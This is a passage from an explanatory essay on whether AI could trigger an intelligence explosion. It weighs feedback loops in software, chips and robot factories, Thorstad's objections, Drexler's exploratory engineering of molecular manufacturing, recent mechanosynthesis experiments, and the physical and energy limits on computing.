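| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | About 90% |

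Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research involves more varied tasks, and specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another without writing it down. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have developed more slowly.

The delays limit how suddenly each loop could take off. A factory can start making a new chip within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that making as many chips as already existed would take about a year. But some software changes, such as fine-tuning a trained model, take far less than three months. The delays might also shrink as AI speeds up the work.

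The slower loops, which run through hardware research and robot factories, are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. In the past, each doubling of spending on hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. In factories, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, provided that raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improved their own design, output would more than double. So even if software progress stalled, an explosion could still happen later and more gradually through hardware. These likelihoods are judgements, and nobody has observed any of these loops running without people.

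### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported" growth assumptions, a description he softened from "implausible" in a 2022 draft. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects such rapid growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing it to be physically possible is not enough.

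Thorstad's first specific objection is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars that companies spent on research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by putting far more effort into research, as its productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. AI can't escape the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

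Ideas do get harder to find, but the research model already includes this problem as β. Harder ideas slow progress only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for them. The figures for chips support continued acceleration. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, in keeping with Moore's law. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the pace of progress held steady, so research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors, which puts the returns at about 5, far above the threshold. Much of that effort went into laboratories and equipment, so the returns to thinking alone would be lower. Drug research looks much less promising, and the chess estimate of 0.83 suggests that some kinds of software research also fall short.

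The second objection is that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. If AI eliminates almost nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time and can't reduce the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. The same could happen to research if people still had to do a tenth of the work.

The height of this ceiling depends on whether plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. If it can't, automating 90 per cent of the tasks can raise research output at most tenfold, even if people concentrate on the rest. Tadepalli, using an intermediate degree of substitution from an Epoch AI model, puts the ceiling at about 370-fold. The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks, reaching a hundredfold at 99 per cent automation even with no substitution. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks likewise do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances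 fast enough. The objection then depends on how quickly AI can take over the last tasks, and there is little evidence about that.

Bottlenecks could still cut an acceleration short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the software while another part holds back the whole system. Some parts are also close to their limits. If a routine already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast.

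Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow. Thorstad has some sympathy with them but assumes for the sake of argument that it is. Chalmers thinks the argument for a singularity does not need the concept of intelligence. It needs only some ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and that rises together with something people care about. Programming is a plausible example, since better programmers might create AI systems that program better still.

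This reply saves the argument but weakens its conclusion. An explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers admits that wisdom may not. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help with AI research from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. They expect any early acceleration to be greater in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and software.

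The disagreement with Thorstad is also partly about how much the singularity hypothesis claims. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, but defines it as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. A large speed-up that later faded would fit that definition but not the one Thorstad attacks. Because estimates of the returns are so close to 1, the evidence supports the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

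### Experiments, money and laboratories

Most of these models assume that thinking sets the pace of research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and they count the rest as experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold on the same stock of chips, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, but attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of the model, so the 49 per cent figure does not reflect it.

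Some improvements also help only in very large models. One study found that better algorithms cut the cost of the first stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training computation, whichever is smaller. If training computation stays at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms don't help without more chips. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but the case shows how an acceleration with a fixed number of chips could stall. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a shortage of training data could also slow progress.

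Better AI can also create an economic loop by bringing in revenue that pays for more computing power and data. In a simplified version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. A research loop with a strength of 0.8 would not be enough alone, but economic loops worth 0.3 would raise the total to 1.1. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar result for the whole economy, where advances in one field of research also help the others. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone may not.

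Money can also run out. AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, so the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on sales. Spending that started at $10 billion and tripled every year would pass $100 trillion, close to the annual output of the whole world, in less than nine years. Political opposition could interrupt the loop sooner. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States because of local opposition.

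Outside AI research, the slowest step is often a physical test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, though this would take far more than ten times the current research effort because ideas get harder to find. But the paper initially assumes that machine thinking can replace human research, much of which consists of growing cells, testing materials and monitoring patients.

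If AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck can move to later stages such as testing and checking. Scientists would then have more hypotheses than they could test, although AI might also help them pick the better ones. Automated laboratories could run more tests at once, but a trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years.

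## How can anyone judge the feasibility of technology that cannot yet be built?

Faster research can only deliver technologies that are possible. Forecasts of a singularity often depend on machines that cannot yet be built or tested, such as the tiny robots that Kurzweil expected to scan the brain from inside its capillaries. People who disagree about whether such a machine is "feasible" are often answering different questions. The table lists four of these questions and the answers for a rocket to orbit as of 1903.

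| Question | What would answer it | A rocket to orbit in 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Does known physics permit it? | Established physical law | Yes |
| Is there a design that would work with margin to spare? | Calculation from the known properties of materials and parts | In outline |
| Is there a path of tools leading to it? | A series of machines, each of which helps to make the next | Nobody knew |
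| Can anyone do it now? | Applied physics and engineering practice | No |

Engineers usually ask whether something can be built with present capabilities, because their clients want something they can use soon. For a singularity forecast to be right, the technology must be physically possible, a workable design must exist, a series of tools must lead to it, and progress through that series must be fast. The technology doesn't have to be buildable today. Evidence about speed has to come from trends and feedback loops, but calculation can settle whether some of the other conditions hold decades in advance.

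### Exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, calls this kind of calculation exploratory engineering. As LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains, its designs lead to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce, whereas designs in ordinary engineering lead to a product.

The method requires caution, so the analyst relies on established science and assumes no new discoveries. The analyst also chooses the parts that are easiest to analyse over those that would perform best. Drexler's molecular computers, for example, use sliding rods instead of electronics because the motion of a rod is easier to calculate. Wide margins allow for remaining errors. If a beam's strength is known only to within a factor of two, the design might rely on only a fifth of the estimate. Drexler, quoted by Farnam Street,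 also advises building systems from separate modules so that a fault in one part does not affect the others.

A sound analysis sets a lower bound on what future engineers could achieve, and they may do much better with parts that nobody can analyse today. It gives no date for the technology, because it concerns what Drexler, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, calls "the timeless implications of known physical law".

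Having several options helps a designer more than it helps a scientist. At least two of three rival accounts of an animal's ancestry must be wrong, whereas an engineer with three ideas for a pump needs only one to work. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats Drexler's example of a molecular machine with five essential parts and ten plausible ways to make each. Suppose each option has a 50 per cent chance of working. A design that commits to one option per part has a 3 per cent chance of success, but the chance that every part has at least one working option is 99.5 per cent.

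That calculation assumes the options fail independently. If all ten pumps rely on the same mistaken idea about friction between molecules, ten options are no better than one.

### The rocket equation

Drexler's main precedent is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903. A rocket speeds up by throwing exhaust backwards, but it has to carry the fuel it has not yet burned. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows how much fuel a given change of speed requires:

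Δv = u × ln(m0/m1)

Δv is the change in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust, m0 is the rocket's mass with full tanks, m1 is its mass with empty tanks, and ln is the natural logarithm.

In modern figures, reaching orbit takes a speed change of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. The mass ratio m0/m1 is then e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. Propellant makes up 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch, which leaves 12 per cent for the tanks, engines and cargo.

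That is a thin margin, but a rocket can drop empty tanks on the way. If each of two stages provides half the required change in speed, each needs a ratio of only 2.9, which leaves about a third of the mass at the start of each burn for everything other than propellant.

Orbit was therefore demonstrably possible 54 years before Sputnik, though the equation did not show when it would be achieved or how much it would cost. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying that physicists understood rocket propulsion well, but nobody yet had the metalworking techniques and engineering expertise to build large aerospace vehicles.

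The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. Its exhaust moved at about 3 kilometres per second, so a single stage would have needed a mass ratio of about 23 to reach orbit. Its designers therefore had it drop boosters on the way up. The analysis had correctly shown at least one way to reach orbit, but the first engineers to get there used a different one.

### Factories made of molecules

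Drexler applied the same method to molecular manufacturing, which many singularity writers rely on to explain how fast thinking would lead to fast physical change. Molecular manufacturing would build objects by positioning reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants, which Drexler calls mechanosynthesis.

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) explored the possibilities broadly. *Nanosystems* (1992) covered a narrower range and applied a more conservative standard of proof, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2015). He also told Open Philanthropy that the concept doesn't include a "universal assembler" that could make any possible object.

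*Nanosystems* proposes devices that could each perform more than a million operations a second, positioning molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of most chemical bonds. Small machines can work this fast because an arm a millionth as long, moving at the same speed, completes its stroke in a millionth of the time.

Even so, a useful factory would need an enormous number of devices. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, the physicist Richard Jones (2008) points out that a human cell contains about 10^14 atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells. One device placing a million atoms a second would take three years to build a cell and about 250 billion years to build a pancreas. Drexler's factories would therefore run huge numbers of devices in parallel and also build more factories.

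Heat is an obvious problem, because molecules at room temperature never stop shaking. Exploratory engineering can deal with this one fairly directly. The typical displacement of a springy arm is

σ = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. At any given moment, the chance that it is more than 0.1 nanometres off in a particular direction is about one in a million. If the arm is two and a half times as stiff, the chance falls to about one in 10^14. This is why Drexler favoured diamond-like materials, which are extremely stiff. But the calculation shows only that a molecule would be in the right place, and Drexler's best-known critic doubted that this was enough.

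### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), argued in 2001 that a machine for placing single atoms would need several "fingers" to control each reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they moved. He and Drexler debated the point in letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

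Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His devices would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes don't need fingers either, and nor do ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells.

Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but pointed out that they need water, and that biology can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that Drexler's machines would have the same limits if they used enzymes, and would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would work without water. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions.

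In his last letter, Smalley made a better objection than the one about fingers. A robot arm that pushes two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one. Many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, while the arm controls only a few directions of motion. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler had theoretical arguments but no experiments, so neither man could show how long the list was.

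Smalley then told Drexler that by failing to provide a working strategy, he had in effect conceded that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, because a missing strategy is a gap in the path of tools needed to build the technology. Tsiolkovsky had no strategy for manufacturing a launch vehicle either.

### Two verdicts on the design

Congress asked the US National Research Council to judge the feasibility of molecular self-assembly, and the council's committee decided to consider molecular manufacturing as well. Its chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), in the review *A Matter of Size*, concluded that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but concerned devices that nobody could yet build. Experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. The committee thought that theorists could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems, but that nobody could reliably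 predict what engineers would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Tsiolkovsky's paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators, which would lift cargo into space along a cable. People remember rockets as a precedent partly because they worked. The comparison to space elevators helps correct for this, since nobody has built one in the twenty years since the review.

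The chapter estimates one date, which it extrapolates from a trend. If the smallest features chipmakers could print kept halving in size every five years, they would reach atomic size in about 40 years.

Richard Jones agrees that Drexler's proposals don't obviously break physical laws. But in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post from around 2005 on his blog Soft Machines, he objects that many vital components of the designs in *Nanosystems* are "black boxes". He also thinks proponents seriously underestimate how much strong surface forces and random molecular motion would disrupt scaled-down gears, and he sees a huge gap between existing tools and the ones Drexler needs. Jones considers living cells proof that some kind of advanced nanotechnology is possible, but he expects it to use soft, flexible machines like those in cells.

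*IEEE Spectrum*, which published Jones's 2008 article, blurred this distinction by presenting an argument about which design would work as a claim about what physics permits. Its contents page said that tiny medical robots "violate the laws of physics". Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* points out that the article's actual subtitle said they would be "more bio than bot".

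*The hard limits of hard nanotech* responds to the objection about random motion by pointing out that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence that heat doesn't make such precision impossible. It is weaker evidence for Drexler's machines, because a microscope's tip is attached to a large, rigid instrument, while a molecular arm would have to be stiff on its own. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* lists the simulations one critic requested, which would include realistic thermal noise, friction and heat build-up in gears and motors.

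### What laboratories can do in 2026

The physicist Philip Moriarty commented on Jones's post that nobody had demonstrated even one mechanosynthetic step of the kind *Nanosystems* described. Experimenters have since demonstrated such steps. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, reported removing single hydrogen atoms in 2025 and building small carbon structures in 2026.

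An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. CBN's researchers reverse the arrangement. They stand individual molecules on a surface and position a flat silicon chip above them, so that each molecule serves as both a microscope tip and a tool, and the chip is the building site. Each tool carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they transfer a pair:

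1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. They raise the voltage to detach the iodine and expose the carbon.
3. They turn the voltage off and bring the chip closer, going 0.05 nanometres deeper with each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. They pull the chip back. The bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the pair settles across the two reactive spots.

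The group placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also added second pairs to existing ones to make chains of four atoms. The four steps of one eight-atom pattern had success rates of 84 to 97 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of finishing the pattern without an error.

Errors accumulate quickly in larger structures. If each step succeeds 97 per cent of the time, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only 5 per cent of the time. Unless the builders could repair mistakes, an even chance of placing a million pairs correctly would require fewer than one error in 1.4 million steps. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report a simple repair, removing a stray silicon atom with another tool.

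Their experiments also bear on Smalley's objection. On the prepared surface, the tool that Cowie and colleagues used put a first carbon pair in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts. On bare silicon, it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues then shortened the tool's legs and replaced one of its germanium atoms with carbon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, though 163 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of about 2 per cent.

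Smalley was right that pushing molecules together is not enough, since the same tool gives different results on different surfaces. But he was wrong that precise chemistry requires something like an enzyme in a liquid. These reactions, still few in number, work in a vacuum, and the researchers controlled them by changing the tool and its surroundings, as Drexler had suggested.

A molecular factory is still very far off. The carbon transfers took place at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, although silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin. Each transfer uses up a tool. The researchers also take a new image after every small change in depth, whereas *Nanosystems* calls for a million operations a second. A large instrument, rather than a molecular arm, moves the chip.

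Other groups are trying different routes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can move individual molecules. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes a route through protein design, which Drexler anticipated in his first paper on the subject in 1981. Proteins already work as motors, pumps and cables in cells, and biochemists can now design new ones. Nobody has yet shown how to get from these soft machines to the stiff ones described in *Nanosystems*.

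Predictions about "atomic-scale manufacturing" can also refer to more modest technology. Gao (2026), in *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*, reports that the Nanjing University physicist Song Fengqi thinks a wave of industrial development may come within ten years. Song's examples include materials one atom thick and less damaging ways to process chips. These could become valuable industries without leading to a factory that builds more factories.

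### Applying the four questions to superintelligence

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought is physically possible at that power. No known physical law limits thought to living cells, though a sceptic could argue that it requires them.

The human brain is only indirect evidence about whether far more capable minds are possible. Evolution had to build it from cells, power it with food and fit it through the birth canal, so it is very unlikely to be the best mind that physics allows. Scientific communities also solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, so one person's abilities don't set the limit on problem-solving. At the brain's efficiency, 20 megawatts would power a million human-level minds.

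These arguments best support Vinge's weak form of superhuman intelligence, a human-like mind running very fast. They give less support to his strong form, a mind qualitatively different from a human's.

There is also no design for a superintelligence that anyone could analyse as Tsiolkovsky analysed a rocket, with an equation relating its fuel to its speed. No equation relates the structure of a neural network to the discoveries it will be able to make, so engineers train a network and then test it to find out what it can do. They can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but that accuracy is an unreliable guide to its other abilities. Exploratory engineering needs parts whose behaviour can be calculated, so for now it can't provide a lower bound on what AI could become.

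Drexler had detailed designs for molecular manufacturing but lacked the tools to start building them. AI companies already have tools that keep improving, but no design shows where the improvement will end. Superintelligence therefore looks easier to reach than a molecular factory but harder to analyse in advance. The evidence for a path to superintelligence consists mainly of trends in AI capability and uncertain estimates of how much AI can speed up its own development. Public AI systems outperform people at many intellectual tasks, but not yet at nearly all of them.

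### Pinker's objection and two common errors

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. He pointed to domed cities, commuting by jet pack, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, which were common in the futuristic visions of his childhood but never arrived.

Pinker is right that imagining a superintelligent machine, however vividly, is not evidence that one could be built. But his objection doesn't apply to calculations and working examples, which are evidence. It is strongest against forecasts of minds that differ from ours in quality, because those forecasts have the least calculation to support them.

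Pinker's examples are also poor evidence of impossibility. A rocket pack carried a pilot in 1961, though its fuel lasted only about 20 seconds, and no physical law forbids a domed city. These technologies mostly failed because they were expensive, dangerous or not very useful. They show that a technology won't necessarily arrive just because physics permits it.

Even a good design and adequate tools may not be enough to get a machine built. Charles Babbage designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in the 1840s. The Science Museum in London completed its calculating section in 1991, using a precision that Babbage's contemporaries could have achieved, and it worked. The machine went unbuilt for almost 150 years mainly because nobody would pay for it.

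The opposite error is to infer that something is impossible because nobody can do it now. Smalley himself had warned against both errors, and Drexler quoted him in his open letter as saying that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

Both errors were tempting when Jones wrote his blog post. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, thought a molecular fabricator could plausibly be built within a decade, but two decades later there isn't one. Moriarty was correct that nobody had yet demonstrated a single step, but anyone who concluded from this that the steps were impossible would have been proved wrong by 2025.

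## How much further do the laws of physics allow computing to go?

Exploratory engineering gives a lower bound on what future engineers could build. Physical law sets upper bounds, which apply to any computer, no matter who or what designs it. The best-known ones concern heat, speed, memory and the time signals take to travel, and they are far above what today's machines achieve. The limits likely to matter over the next few decades are much closer, and come from chips, cooling, electricity and factories.

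### The cost of erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between the bit's two possible earlier states must pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

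Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard many bits in every clock cycle, up to one per gate.

Landauer's limit doesn't apply to operations that a computer can undo. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with such operations. One example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. A reversible computer can therefore run a program, copy the answer and run the program backwards to clear its working memory.

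Reversible computing needs extra steps and memory, and its circuits waste energy if they switch quickly. Correcting errors also means erasing bits, so even a reversible computer produces some heat.

Today's logic gates typically use about 100,000 times Landauer's minimum, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), which adds that the minimum applies only to idealised, slow operation. Separate limits restrict how fast a computer can run for a given amount of heat. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, tested one of these limits on a simulated machine that computes at the energy scale of thermal motion. The machine came within 40 per cent of the limit on efficiency without losing accuracy on a standard classification task. This suggests useful computing is possible near the limit, but the task was simple, and a simulation leaves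 out many of the problems of building a device.

### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to reach a state distinguishable from its current one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer with energy E can perform at most

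2E/πħ operations per second

Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't help, because each gate then runs proportionally slower.

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this formula to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. Counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) gives about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962, whose modern form is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram. Critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives Lloyd's figure a firmer basis.

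Lloyd's machine is not a usable computer. To put all of its energy into computing, it would have to convert all of its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, a state that Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion and that nobody knows how to control. If one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output, to pass through the surface of a one-litre box.

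Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10^40 operations per second. To keep its heat below a kilowatt at room temperature, it would have to be almost perfectly reversible, erasing a bit in no more than about one of every 3 × 10^16 operations.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

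2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram and a radius of one metre, Sandberg puts the limit at about 10^43 bits. A real kilogram would hold far less, because only a black hole reaches the bound, and a black hole one metre in radius would have more than 100 times the mass of the Earth. Lloyd estimates about 10^31 bits for the kilogram in a litre.

### Signals and expansion

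No signal travels faster than light. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time. A signal would take about 6,000 cycles to cross a computer one kilometre wide, and more than 16 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit. Very large computers therefore suit work that splits into independent parts, and a mind the size of a solar system might work more like a society than a single thinker.

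The speed of light also limits expansion into space. A civilisation that spreads in every direction at light speed can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 after time t. Because this volume grows with the cube of time, its percentage growth rate keeps falling, so resources can't keep growing exponentially. After a century of expansion, the reachable volume takes another 26 years to double, and after a thousand years it takes another 260.

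The limit is a long way off, however. If world energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's output in about a thousand years.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* uses the same energy and memory limits to estimate that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations so far. A number that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes that total in 399 years, so even a growth model without a mathematical singularity may not stay physically realistic for long.

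### From today's chips to Lloyd's limit

The H100 performs about 10^15 calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If we treat that as the rate for one kilogram of hardware, Lloyd's limit is 5.4 × 10^35 times higher, or about 119 doublings. Newer chips are several times faster, which removes a few doublings, but counting the mass of the server and cooling equipment adds some back.

Lloyd's operations are also smaller. He counts elementary steps such as flipping one bit, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes many such steps. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, or roughly a thousand logic gates. Counting each multiplication as a thousand elementary operations removes another ten doublings and leaves 109. For the ordinary-matter computer, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 83 doublings to 73.

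Computation per dollar has recently doubled about every 1.7 years. At that pace, 119 doublings would take about two centuries. Lloyd made a similar extrapolation of Moore's law and got 250 years, but called it highly unlikely that the trend would last. Physics leaves room for that many doublings, but engineers may not find a way to achieve them.

### Comparing computers with the brain

The brain is a more familiar standard. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that it performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt, counting each signal that crosses a connection as one operation. The estimate is based on the average firing rate of neurons, the number of connections per neuron and the brain's energy use. At about 20 watts, the figure used in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), the brain would perform between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 operations per second.

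Kurzweil's estimate was 30 to 300 times higher, mainly because he assumed each connection is much more active. The RTX 4090 graphics card, which fell far short of his target, is within the newer range. So a forecast of when $1,000 will buy a brain's computing power can shift by a decade or more depending on the estimate. Nobody knows how many chip calculations it takes to do the useful work of one connection, so even the newer range is rough.

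Chips are also approaching the brain's energy efficiency. Most of the 170 AI accelerators surveyed in *More than MACs* fall below 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach that level. According to the paper, the remaining gap could close within a decade.

Learning still takes computers much more energy than it takes brains. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent leading training runs at around 10^26. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years, roughly half of what an average American household uses in a year. Training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

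The brain is far from the physical limits. *More than MACs* estimates that each of its operations uses between ten million and a hundred million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Even if an operation has to erase ten bits, the laws of physics would allow a machine at least a million times as efficient as the brain.

### The nearer ceilings

Jafari and colleagues include Bremermann-type and Bekenstein-type limits in their model of self-improving AI, alongside limits from electricity supply, electrical losses and cooling. The lowest limit stops growth first, and for any computer that engineers know how to build, it will be one of the last three.

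**Chip efficiency.** In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The estimate excludes reversible logic but counts the energy needed to charge a chip's wiring, which earlier estimates tended to leave out. Moving data can take far more energy than calculating with it. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much as a 16-bit calculation.

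According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, conventional chips would reach their efficiency limit between about 2035 and 2044.

A different kind of chip could go further. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit calculation has to erase about ten bits, since two numbers go in and only one comes out. Landauer's limit then allows about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in early 2025. This three-millionfold improvement, or 22 doublings, would take about 44 years at the current rate.

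**Heat.** A block of circuits twice as wide, deep and tall produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. Packing chips more densely therefore makes cooling harder. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027. At its peak, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power as 65 households. Liquid cooling can handle this, but it uses energy too. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips.

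AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and their power needs have been doubling roughly every year. If that continued, in about seven years they would need as much electricity as the world uses now. Either the trend will slow by then or electricity generation will have to grow extremely fast.

Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will start. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of global electricity, or an average of 108 gigawatts. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend holds. The IEA gives more weight to shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up, because electricity is cheap compared with the chips it powers, so companies can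 afford new generating capacity.

C. C. Wei, the chief executive of the chipmaker TSMC, said in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to SemiWiki. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* forecasts that supply will stay tight for about three years.

Some of this delay has nothing to do with physics. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that a factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, because US permits take longer and builders don't work around the clock. Robots and faster permits could shorten the wait but not eliminate it, so each generation in the chip production loop takes some minimum time.

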